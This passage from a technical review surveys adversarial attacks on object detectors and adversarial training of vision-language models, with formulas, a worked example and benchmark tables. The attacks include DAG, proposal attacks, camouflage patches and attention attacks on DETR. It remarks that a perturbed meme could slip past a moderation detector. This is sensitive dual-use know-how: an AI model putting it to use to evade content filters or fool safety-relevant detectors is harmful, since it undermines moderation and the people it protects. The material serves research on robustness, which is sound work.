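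The result was similar for faces. A small perturbation hid a man's face from a Faster R-CNN face detector in all 60 frames used to make the perturbation, but the detector found the face in 16 of 20 frames from a new video. With a large perturbation, it found the face in 1 of the 20.

Lu and colleagues also tested their images on YOLO, which predicts boxes and labels in one pass from a fixed grid. The small single-image perturbations had no effect on it. Lu and colleagues say the larger patterns fooled YOLO about half the time, but in their detailed counts YOLO still found the sign in 185 of 260 frames, compared with 12 for Faster R-CNN. YOLO missed the sign much more often in front of trees, where it found 47 of 104, than against the sky, where it found 138 of 156.

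Only the most extreme of three patterns clearly worked when printed and stuck on a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with that pattern in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. It detected the sign with either of the other two patterns about as often as the ordinary signs beside it.

Lu and colleagues concluded that the box prediction step "acts as a form of natural defense", but their results support this only for patterns that must work across many views. An uploaded meme is a single file that the detector always receives from the same angle. This makes the detector easier to fool, as long as the perturbation survives any resizing by the platform.

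### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked single photographs with changes too small to notice. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats each region proposal as a separate classification problem and attacks all of them together.

The attack first assigns a wrong label to every proposal. For each image it draws a random rearrangement of the label list in which no label keeps its place, so if "dog" becomes "car", every dog box in that image gets the target "car". Write f_c(X, tₙ) for the raw score that the detector gives to label *c* for the *n*-th box in image *X*. With lₙ as the correct label and l′ₙ as the assigned wrong one, the loss is

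L = Σₙ [ f_lₙ(X, tₙ) − f_l′ₙ(X, tₙ) ]

Each term is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score, so lowering the sum pushes the correct scores down and the wrong ones up.

Before every step, the attack checks which boxes still get their correct label. Xie and colleagues call these the active targets, and only they contribute to the gradient:

rₘ = Σ over active boxes of [ ∇f_l′ₙ − ∇f_lₙ ]

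This saves computation, because most boxes drop out as the attack goes on. It also stops the attack from wasting its changes on boxes that are already wrong. The attack then rescales the result so that the largest change to any pixel value is half a brightness level:

r′ₘ = 0.5 · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞

This step keeps the proportions of the gradient, so pixels with little influence hardly change, whereas the sign step in projected gradient descent moves every pixel by the same amount. The attack ends when no active boxes remain, or after 150 steps.

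DAG has no perturbation budget in the usual sense. The changes stay small because each step is small and the attack stops early. It took 41 to 47 steps on average against two of the detectors that Xie and colleagues tested.

### An example with three boxes

Suppose an image has three proposals. Boxes A and B both cover a dog and are assigned the wrong label "car", while box C covers a person and is assigned the wrong label "bird". The margins of the correct labels are 5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C, so the loss is 7.5.

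For simplicity, suppose the image has only three pixel values and the gradients are constant. Raising the first, second or third pixel value by one level reduces the margin of box A by 4, −1 or 2, of box B by 3, 1 or 0, and of box C by −2, 2 or 1, respectively. A negative number means that the margin of the correct label increases. Reducing the margins of A and C therefore requires opposite changes to the first two pixel values.

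All three boxes are active at the start, so the first step adds their gradients, giving (5, 2, 3), and rescales the sum to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The margin of A falls by 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.4. The table follows the attack to its end. A negative margin means the box now has the wrong label.

| Step | Active boxes | Change to the three pixel values | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C |
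|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 2.60 | −0.20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | 0.43 | −1.37 | 1.13 |
| 3 | A, C | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | −1.73 | −2.53 | 0.97 |
| 4 | C | −0.50, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.27 | −1.53 | −1.28 |
| 5 | A | 0.50, −0.13, 0.25 | −2.36 | −2.91 | −0.28 |

The first step makes C slightly harder to fool, because A and B together outweigh it. Once A and B are fooled and drop out, the fourth step targets only C. It fools C, but A is no longer fooled and becomes active again. The fifth step fools A again while C stays fooled, and the attack stops. A real image has more than a million pixel values to change, which leaves far more room to fool all the boxes at once.

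### Why DAG uses 3,000 proposals

DAG directly targets only the boxes in its list, so an attack on the usual 300 or so proposals can fail when the altered image produces new ones.

Xie and colleagues therefore attacked many more boxes than the detector would use. They raised the overlap limit in the proposal network's non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90, so that it deleted only near-identical boxes, and the number of proposals rose to about 3,000. Almost any box that the detector might later choose then lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already made it misclassify, so it tends to misclassify the new box too. From this denser list, they kept the boxes that overlapped a real object at least slightly and for which the detector scored the object's correct label above 0.1. In their tests, a longer list made the attack stronger but also required more steps.

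### What DAG did to Faster R-CNN

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the real object's box by more than a set limit, often 0.5. For each label, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Suppose there are two dogs and the detector reports three dog boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all labels, usually given as a percentage.

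Xie and colleagues tested on 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object categories. Their most accurate Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 72.07 on the original images and 3.36 on the altered ones. Three other versions had mAPs between 58.70 and 69.14 on the original images and between 1.95 and 5.92 on the altered ones.

As a control, they randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. The shuffled version contains the same numbers, so it is the same size by any of the norms in the previous section. With the shuffled perturbations, the detector's mAP was 71.97. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes.

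The perturbations for this detector changed pixels by a root-mean-square of only about 0.4 brightness levels. The method clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 but doesn't round them. Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase every change smaller than half a level, so the attack might be less effective on an uploaded file than in these results.

DAG attacks the detector's labels, whereas a meme classifier takes region features as input. A layer of the detector computes each box's label scores from its region feature, so if the scores change while the layer's weights stay the same, the feature must have changed too.

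### Transfer across training data, architectures and tasks

Xie and colleagues next perturbed images to fool one detector and ran another detector on them. In the table below, ZF and VGG are two backbones for Faster R-CNN, and the years show which PASCAL VOC images the detector was trained on. R-FCN is a different proposal-based detector with a deeper backbone, ResNet-101. The numbers are mAP, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

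| Perturbation made for | ZF, 2007 | ZF, 2007 and 2012 | VGG, 2007 | VGG, 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZF, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZF, 2007 and 2012 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG, 2007 and 2012 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
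| Sum of the two 2007-and-2012 perturbations | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 67.25 |

Perturbations transferred well between detectors with the same backbone and different training data, but poorly between detectors with different backbones. Some of the transfer within a backbone could come from shared training images, because the larger training set includes the smaller one. Xie and colleagues checked this with two ZF detectors trained on separate images. Perturbations made for each detector still lowered the other's mAP, from 56.03 to 25.40 in one direction and from 58.70 to 30.41 in the other.

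The sum of two perturbations fooled both of the detectors used to create them almost as well as the separate perturbations did, and it reduced R-FCN's accuracy more than either one alone. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that different architectures are sensitive to perturbations in roughly unrelated directions.

They also tried semantic segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel in an image. The next table gives mAP for detectors and the average overlap between predicted and correct regions for segmentation networks, both as percentages.

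| Perturbation made for | ZF detector | VGG detector | AlexNet segmentation | VGG segmentation | R-FCN detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 | 80.20 |
| ZF detector | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 | 76.00 |
| VGG detector | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 | 74.50 |
| AlexNet segmentation | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 | 77.09 |
| VGG segmentation | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 | 73.86 |
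| Sum of all four | 5.05 | 5.89 | 4.51 | 5.09 | 64.52 |

The VGG detector lost 12.6 points to a perturbation made for a segmentation network with the same backbone, but only 2.3 points to one made for another detector with a different backbone. A shared backbone mattered more than a shared task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reached the same conclusion with newer networks, and found that attacks also carry over between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which are the same type of backbone at different depths. So an attacker who guesses the wrong public detector but the right type of backbone may still do some harm.

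### Attacks on the proposal stage

If the proposal network outputs no useful boxes, the later stages have nothing to label. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the proposal network directly. They hoped the attack would work on many detectors, since most leading ones had proposal networks of the same general design.

Their loss has two parts. The label loss is

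Σⱼ zⱼ log(sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the proposal network's score that box *j* contains an object. The switch zⱼ is 1 if the box overlaps a real object by more than 0.1 and scores above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Minimizing this pushes good proposals toward a low score, and a box drops out of the sum once its score is low enough, much as in DAG.

The shape loss corrupts the four corrections that shift and stretch each box to fit:

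Σⱼ zⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

Here Δx and Δy move the center of the box, Δw and Δh change its width and height, and τ is a false target that Li and colleagues set to 100,000. Real corrections are nowhere near that value, so the loss pushes the corrections as far off as possible. The formulas add the two losses without weights, and the squared distance to such a large target has a very steep slope, so the shape loss probably determines most of the direction of each step.

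On 3,000 images from COCO, a benchmark with 80 categories, the attack lowered the mAP of the Faster R-CNN whose proposal network it targeted from 59.2 to 5.1. Random noise lowered it to 58.7. The same perturbations were less effective against other detectors, lowering a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone from 59.5 to 47.9 and R-FCN from 60.1 to 54.5. When Li and colleagues added up perturbations made for five different proposal networks, at half strength, R-FCN fell to 47.0. Proposal networks with the same design but different backbones evidently have different weaknesses.

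Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, combined an attack on the proposals with one on the labels. They designed patterns for clothing that hide a person from Faster R-CNN or make it report a dog or a bird. For the proposal stage, they minimized the average over all proposals of

ℒ(sᵢ, y) + sᵢ · ‖dᵢ − Δdᵢ‖₁

The first term measures how far the score sᵢ is from *y*, the score for background. The second moves the box coordinates dᵢ toward a distorted position Δdᵢ. Because sᵢ multiplies the second term, the attack gives the most weight to moving the boxes that the network is most confident about. The first 100 rounds of optimization attacked only the proposals, and later rounds also attacked the labels and the final box corrections.

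Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes. With patterns on eight areas of clothing, a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone recognized a standing person in 7% of images, compared with 98% without them. When the patterns were optimized against the labels alone, it recognized the person in 18%. For seated people, whose clothing was partly out of view, the figures were 46% for the full attack and 54% for labels alone. Attacking the proposals as well lowered recognition further in every pose, but attacking the labels accounted for most of the drop.

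These patterns also affected detectors with no separate proposal stage. Patterns made for the VGG version of Faster R-CNN reduced recognition of a walking person from 100% to 69% for YOLOv3 and to 72% for RetinaNet. The result is weak evidence about subtle perturbations, since the patterns cover much of the body and are easy to see.

### Detectors without proposals

DETR, a detector from 2020, uses no region proposals or non-maximum suppression. Its encoder uses self-attention to mix information between the cells of a feature map. A decoder then turns a fixed number of learned queries into predictions, each either an object with a box or "no object". Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates. DINO, a more accurate successor, restricts each position's attention to a few sampled points.

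Perturbations made for older detectors are much less effective against DETR and DINO. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) lists results on COCO, using a stricter mAP that averages over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. DETR scores 42.1 on clean images, 28.6 under DAG perturbations made on another model, and 24.7 under those of Li and colleagues. A version of DINO with a large transformer backbone, Swin-L, scores 56.8 on clean images, 50.7 under the DAG perturbations, and 49.5 under those of Li and colleagues.

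Neither model withstands an attack designed for it. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the encoder's attention rather than the detector's output. Each position inside a detected object has raw attention values that determine how much it attends to other positions, and they used projected gradient descent to push these values toward false targets. In one version all the targets are equal, so the position attends to the whole image evenly and loses its specific context. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, this version lowered DETR's score from 42.1 to 0.97. Another version, which reverses the order of the attention values, lowered DINO's score from 56.8 to 1.44. Random perturbations with the same budget left DETR at 39.9 and DINO at 56.2.

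An earlier attack in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) had brought DETR down to 4.1 and DINO to 7.3 with the same budget. Removing proposals and non-maximum suppression defeats attacks aimed at those steps, but it also helps the attacker by letting gradients pass more smoothly from the output back to the pixels.

### Transfer between current detectors

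Winter and colleagues compared recent attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions, with training on COCO and testing on PASCAL VOC. The table shows results for two of the attacks. EBAD changes labels by combining perturbations from several detectors. OSFD distorts the features inside one detector, suppressing the strongest and amplifying those around them. The last four columns give the percentage of the detector's clean mAP that the attack removed.

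| Detector tested | Backbone | Clean mAP | EBAD, made for YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD, made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
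| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, but their figures support this only for DINO. OSFD perturbations made on Faster R-CNN removed 93.4% of the accuracy of DETR, a transformer without proposals, and 77.6% of the accuracy of Mask R-CNN, which had a transformer backbone in this test. DINO's resistance must have some other source, perhaps the size of its backbone. The attack made on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone belongs to the same Swin family as DINO's, reduced DINO's accuracy the most.

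A test by Jayasundara and colleagues supports this. They gave DETR and DINO the same ResNet-50 backbone and transferred perturbations between them. DINO's score fell from 49.2 to 12.19, and DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35. With a smaller backbone shared with the source model, DINO was no longer hard to attack with transferred perturbations, though the attack and the source model also differed from those in the benchmark.

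OSFD's strong results suggest that distorting internal features transfers better than attacking final labels. They also show that a norm can be a poor guide to how visible a perturbation is. OSFD changes no pixel value by more than 7 levels, the lowest limit of any attack in the benchmark. Yet its images differed more from the originals than those of an attack with a limit of 10, on a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity.

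Other studies disagree about how well attacks transfer between families of detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, by Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), found that attacks transfer well among variants of DETR but much less well from DETR to Faster R-CNN. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images made to attack YOLOv8 succeeded 80.44% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 84.37% on RetinaNet, compared with 16.23% for DAG.

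Results for adversarial patches, visible patterns that cover part of a scene, conflict in the same way. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made for YOLOv5 fooled YOLOv2 in 87.05% of cases, but patches made for YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90%. Patches made for a variant of DETR fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches made for YOLO detectors fooled the DETR variant in 16.19% to 61.90% of cases. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), however, describes strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The studies use different attacks and often define success differently, so weak transfer in one study may only mean that its attack wasn't built to transfer.

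There is little evidence on whether attacks on detectors also work on classifiers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for convolutional detectors also disrupted transformer-based image classifiers. But it didn't compare them with ordinary patches or random noise, so part of the effect may have come from covering the image.

### Resizing and reimplementation

Small technical differences can undo an attack even when the attacker has the right model. Many detectors resize an image before processing it, and the attack of Yahn and colleagues perturbs the resized version. Winter and colleagues ran this attack against DETR and measured an mAP of 13.23. When they scaled the altered images back to their original dimensions, as an attacker would need to do to replace the original file, the mAP recovered to 66.56. An attacker can try to avoid this by including the resizing step in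 the gradient calculation, but this requires knowing which resizing method the target uses.

Winter and colleagues also tested TOG, a family of attacks that follow the gradients of a detector's loss. Its basic version lowered the mAP of the YOLOv3 implementation it came with from 78.72 to 1.88. On another YOLOv3 implementation, in a widely used software package, it lowered the mAP only from 75.84 to 59.47. An attacker who targets a frozen extractor therefore needs the weights and image processing of the version the platform runs, not just the detector's name.

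### Training detectors on attacked images

Adversarial training can also make detectors more robust. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on images altered by OSFD. Its mAP rose from 6.6 to 69.1 on images attacked with OSFD and fell from 75.8 to 73.5 on clean images. Protection against one attack didn't always extend to others. A model trained on strong EBAD perturbations had an mAP of only 49.4 against OSFD. Training on a mix of three parts OSFD images to one part EBAD images gave an mAP of 68.9 against OSFD and 64.8 against the strongest version of EBAD.

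These figures may overstate the protection. Fine-tuning on unaltered images alone raised the mAP against a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training photographs that resemble the test photographs more closely. But if the test attacks were made for the original weights, any change to the weights would weaken the attacks, and an attacker who targeted the fine-tuned model could do better. The adversarial training also used a fixed set of altered images instead of making new ones as the weights changed.

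Winter and colleagues also cite evidence that starting with an adversarially trained backbone makes a detector much more robust, without changing the rest of the design. The public detector used to extract most region features had no such training.

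## Perturbing region features directly during training

Adversarial training can perturb any vectors inside a model, not only its input. In the first experiment with adversarial training, perturbing hidden layers helped more than perturbing pixels.

### Hidden layers in the first papers

Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. They also kept a separate pool for each layer, containing slightly altered versions of that layer's output that made the network misclassify the digit, and used it to train all the layers above. The network misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalizes large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which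 switches off random units during training.

Szegedy and colleagues found that accuracy improved only when they perturbed the layer outputs as well as the pixels. Adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the pixels or the lower layers. The researchers called these initial observations, gave no figures for individual layers, and left a systematic comparison to future work.

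A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues got different results. The earlier network used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, but many of theirs used units with no upper limit. Training can make the outputs of such units so large that a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by 3, giving 6. A perturbation of 0.5 changes the result by 1.5. If training multiplies the unit's output by 100 and divides the next weight by 100, the result is still 6. The same perturbation now changes it by only 0.015, even though the network has learned nothing new about digits.

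Rotating the vector of hidden outputs by a small angle avoids this problem, because the size of the change is proportional to the vector's length. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way, but it improved accuracy much less than perturbing the pixels did. In a network whose units' outputs have an upper limit, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the pixels.

Perturbing the last hidden layer also caused the network to fit even its training data poorly, because the one layer of weights above it is too little for the network to learn to resist the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues' best results from perturbing hidden layers never involved the last one.

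Region features should avoid both problems. The detector is frozen, so its outputs can't grow during training. The smaller version of UNITER has twelve transformer layers above the features, which leaves plenty of capacity to learn to resist perturbations, even though the features come from the detector's last hidden layer.

### VILLA

Gan and colleagues called their method VILLA, for Vision-and-Language Large-scale Adversarial training, and used it in both stages of training UNITER. In pre-training, the model learns from captioned images by filling in hidden words and judging whether a caption matches an image. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task, such as answering questions about photographs.

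The detector stays frozen throughout training. VILLA adds a small perturbation δ_img to the region vectors *V* that the detector produces for an image, and leaves the box positions unchanged. For text, it perturbs the word vectors *T* rather than the words themselves, because replacing words could easily change a sentence's meaning. It perturbs only one of the two at a time, pairing altered region vectors with the original text and altered word vectors with the original image.

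The budget limits the Frobenius norm of each perturbation, which is the L₂ length of all its entries together:

‖δ‖_F = √( Σᵢⱼ δᵢⱼ² ) ≤ ε

All the boxes share this budget. With 36 boxes and ε = 1, a perturbation could change each of the 73,728 numbers by about 0.004, or each of the 2,048 numbers in only one box by about 0.022. The usual pixel budget instead limits each value separately.

Since the aim was better accuracy on clean inputs, it didn't matter to Gan and colleagues whether any image would produce V + δ_img.

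### The three-part objective

VILLA adjusts the model's weights θ to minimize the average over the training data of

L_std + R_at + α · R_kl

The first part, L_std, is the ordinary loss on clean inputs, L(f(V, T), y), where *f* is the model and *y* the correct answer. The second is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation of each modality:

R_at = max L(f(V + δ_img, T), y) + max L(f(V, T + δ_txt), y)

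This is the min-max form of adversarial training on pixels, with vectors in place of the image. The third part compares the model's answers with and without the perturbation:

R_kl = max D(f(V + δ_img, T), f(V, T)) + max D(f(V, T + δ_txt), f(V, T))

Here *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions, where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The weight α was between 1 and 2.

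The KL term penalizes changes that the ordinary loss misses. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "brown", and the model gives probabilities of 0.80 for "brown", 0.15 for "black" and 0.05 for "white". A perturbation that swaps the last two leaves "brown" at 0.80. The log loss stays at 0.22, so R_at does not penalize the swap. But *D* rises from 0 to 0.22, so training will push the model to keep all its probabilities steady.

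### One training step

A training example might pair a photograph of a dog with the question "What color is the dog?" and the answer "brown". The procedure starts with a small random perturbation for the region vectors and another for the word vectors, then runs three rounds of calculations before changing any weights.

In each round, the model answers the question with clean inputs, with perturbed region vectors and with perturbed word vectors. Working backward from the losses gives the slopes for the weights and the slopes for the perturbations. The procedure saves a third of the weight slopes for later and uses the perturbation slopes at once:

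δ ← Π( δ + s · g / ‖g‖_F )

Here *g* is the gradient of the two adversarial losses with respect to δ, and *s* is the step size. Dividing *g* by its length makes every step *s* long, however steep the loss is. The projection Π shortens the perturbation if its length exceeds the budget ε. If ε is 1 and the perturbation has length 1.25, Π multiplies every entry by 0.8.

After the third round, the weights change once, using the saved slopes from all three rounds. The model therefore learns from the random starting perturbation and from the perturbations after the first and second steps. The third step doesn't affect the weights because it happens after the last slopes are computed.

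VILLA uses what Gan and colleagues call "free" adversarial training, a scheme they took from FreeLB, a method for language models. Ordinary adversarial training with three steps of projected gradient descent trains the model only on the final perturbation and discards the earlier computation. But each step that computes gradients for the perturbation can also compute them for the model's weights with almost no extra computation, so VILLA keeps the weight gradients from every step. Training still takes about three times as much computation as it does without perturbations.

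For question answering with the smaller UNITER, the step size *s* was only 0.001, so the perturbations used to train the model lay within 0.002 of the random starting point, a distance measured over tens of thousands of numbers. Gan and colleagues don't give a value for ε or the typical magnitude of a region vector, so it is hard to judge how strong the perturbations were.

### Results on clean inputs

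Gan and colleagues tested VILLA on six tasks. The next table shows scores for UNITER-base, the smaller version, on two of them, along with the average of eleven scores from all six. VQA consists of questions about photographs. VCR consists of questions about scenes with people in them, and an answer is correct only if the model also picks the right reason for it.

| Training | VQA | VCR | Average |
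|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.70 | 57.31 | 78.06 |
| Perturbations in pre-training only | 73.03 | 57.82 | 78.57 |
| Perturbations in fine-tuning only | 73.29 | 59.08 | 78.88 |
| Perturbations in both (VILLA) | 73.59 | 59.75 | 79.21 |
| VILLA, region vectors only | 73.50 | 59.68 | |
| VILLA, word vectors only | 73.50 | 59.67 | |

The VCR score of 57.31 comes from Gan and colleagues' own training run. Measured against the published UNITER-base score of 57.76, VILLA's gain on that task is 1.99 points instead of 2.44.

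These gains are modest but appeared on nearly every test. VILLA raised the score of UNITER-large, which has 24 layers, from 74.02 to 74.87 on a second set of VQA questions. A few scores fell slightly. For example, when UNITER-base searched for the photograph that matches a caption, the right one was among its top ten results 95.82% of the time with VILLA and 96.08% without it.

Part of VILLA's gain might come from extra computation. Standard pre-training of UNITER-base took 200,000 steps. VILLA used 100,000 standard steps and 100,000 adversarial ones, and each adversarial step takes about three times as much computation, so VILLA used about twice as much in total. Gan and colleagues didn't test whether standard pre-training would match VILLA if it ran for longer.

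### Why accuracy rose

Adversarial training on pixels usually makes a model less accurate on clean images, sometimes much less. Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA, which feeds the output of an image encoder called CLIP to a language model. LLaVA's average score for captioning clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its accuracy on questions about images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. It didn't become robust either, as both scores dropped to zero under the strongest attack.

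Gan and colleagues have good evidence that VILLA works as a regularizer, which means it keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. They fine-tuned another model, LXMERT, with and without perturbations. The perturbations lowered its accuracy on the training data but raised its accuracy on new data, from 72.52 to 73.18 on VQA. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. Perturbing only the words helped as much as perturbing only the region vectors, so the gain can't depend on anything special about images.

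The KL term also matters. In a comparison limited to fine-tuning, FreeLB, which has no such term, raised UNITER-base's VQA score from 72.70 to only 72.82, while VILLA raised it to 73.29. On VCR, FreeLB achieved most of VILLA's gain over standard training, raising the score from 57.31 to 58.73, compared with 59.30 for VILLA.

None of this explains why perturbing pixels should have a different effect from perturbing region features. Gan and colleagues suggest that perturbing pixels is more "rigid" than perturbing vectors, but they didn't train a model on perturbed pixels to compare. Another possible explanation is that VILLA leaves the detector unchanged, whereas training a whole network on perturbed pixels can damage its ability to recognize what is in an image. The LLaVA result counts against this, because Malik and colleagues also kept the image encoder fixed by default and trained only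 the parts after it.

The size of the change to the vectors is a more likely explanation. A pixel change too small to notice can greatly alter an encoder's output. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the image vectors that LLaVA's language model receives for attacked and original images (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). It was 0.53 with the standard encoder and about 0.95 in a version of LLaVA built on a robust encoder and then trained on attacked images. With that robust encoder, adversarial training reduced performance on clean images only slightly, from 96.1 to 92.1 in captioning and from 51.9% to 49.4% in question answering. VILLA perturbs the region features directly, so no encoder amplifies the change.

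In pixel-level training, researchers set the perturbation strength according to the attack that the model should withstand, even if the model loses accuracy. Gan and colleagues were not defending against an attack, so they could choose whatever strength improved results. Their step sizes ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1 depending on the task and model, which suggests that they tuned them for accuracy on clean data.

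The training objective could also matter. VILLA always includes the loss on clean inputs, while Malik and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Pixel-level training doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked digits equal weight, their pixel-level training improved clean accuracy too. Gan and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial images improved a photograph classifier, as long as the network normalized them separately from clean images.

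One experiment perturbed both pixels and internal vectors in the same model. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA to refuse harmful requests even when someone has altered the accompanying image. They made three versions of their method, each once with perturbed pixels and once with perturbed vectors inside the language model. On a general test of image understanding, where the original model scored 29.9, the pixel versions scored 23.3, 28.9 and 24.2, and the matching vector versions scored 23.4, 28.9 and 25.1. Scores varied by several points across the three versions but by less than one point between pixels and vectors. These vectors mix image and text and come from deep inside the model, so the result may not hold for region features. Still, it suggests that vector-level training isn't inherently harmless, and that VILLA raised accuracy because its perturbations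 were mild and well tuned.

### Tests of robustness

Gan and colleagues didn't test whether VILLA makes a model harder to fool. Three of them followed up with *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020), which tested UNITER and VILLA on nine harder sets of questions about images. It also introduced MANGO, a faster way of perturbing the vectors.

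MANGO trains a second, very small network to turn random noise into perturbations of length 1. This network learns to make the main model err, while the main model learns to answer correctly anyway. Because the small network doesn't take the image as input, it has to find directions that cause errors in general, whereas VILLA computes a new perturbation for each example. A network this small easily gets stuck, so Li and colleagues regularly replaced it with a new one. They also blanked out some region vectors and inserted blank words at random. A training step took 1.44 seconds, compared with 1.92 for VILLA.

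The table shows the results for UNITER-base. The MANGO column shows results for VILLA's pre-trained model fine-tuned with MANGO. The two rows about edited images show the percentage of inconsistent answers, so lower is better.

| Test | UNITER | VILLA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 64.56 | 65.35 | 65.91 |
| Questions combined by logic | 54.54 | 54.90 | 55.44 |
| Similar questions with different answers | 50.00 | 56.17 | 57.58 |
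| Main question and its sub-question both right | 56.80 | 58.29 | 58.94 |
| Questions that need several steps | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.73 |
| Inconsistent answers after image edits | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.43 |
| The same, for counting questions | 40.67 | 38.28 | 38.25 |
| Answer frequencies unlike training (VQA-CP) | 46.93 | 46.39 | 48.63 |
| Answer frequencies unlike training (GQA-OOD) | 53.43 | 54.11 | 55.79 |

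VILLA improved on UNITER in eight of the nine tests. The biggest gain was on similar yes-or-no questions with different answers, where UNITER's score of 50.00 is no better than guessing. VILLA scored half a point lower on VQA-CP, but this may be chance, since Li and colleagues give UNITER's own score on that test as 46.93 in one part of the paper and 47.29 in another.

Only the tests with edited images alter the image itself, for instance by removing an object irrelevant to the question. The detector then computes new region vectors from the edited image. VILLA's answers were more consistent than UNITER's on these tests, which is some evidence that training on artificial changes to the vectors helps with real changes to the image. But the edits were not chosen to fool the model, and Li and colleagues state that they left testing adversarial robustness to later work because no benchmark for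 it existed.

For comparison, adding random Gaussian noise to the region vectors during training raised UNITER's score on reworded questions from 64.56 to 65.17, most of the way to the 65.42 that MANGO's learned noise achieved without the random blanking. On edited images, Gaussian noise barely reduced inconsistent answers, from 8.47% to 8.45%, while learned noise reduced them to 7.52%. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per number, so its length for a single box was about 23, compared with 1 for the learned noise. As with pixels, the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Learned noise on the words alone also reduced inconsistent answers on edited images, to 7.99%, so part of that gain did not require perturbing the region features.

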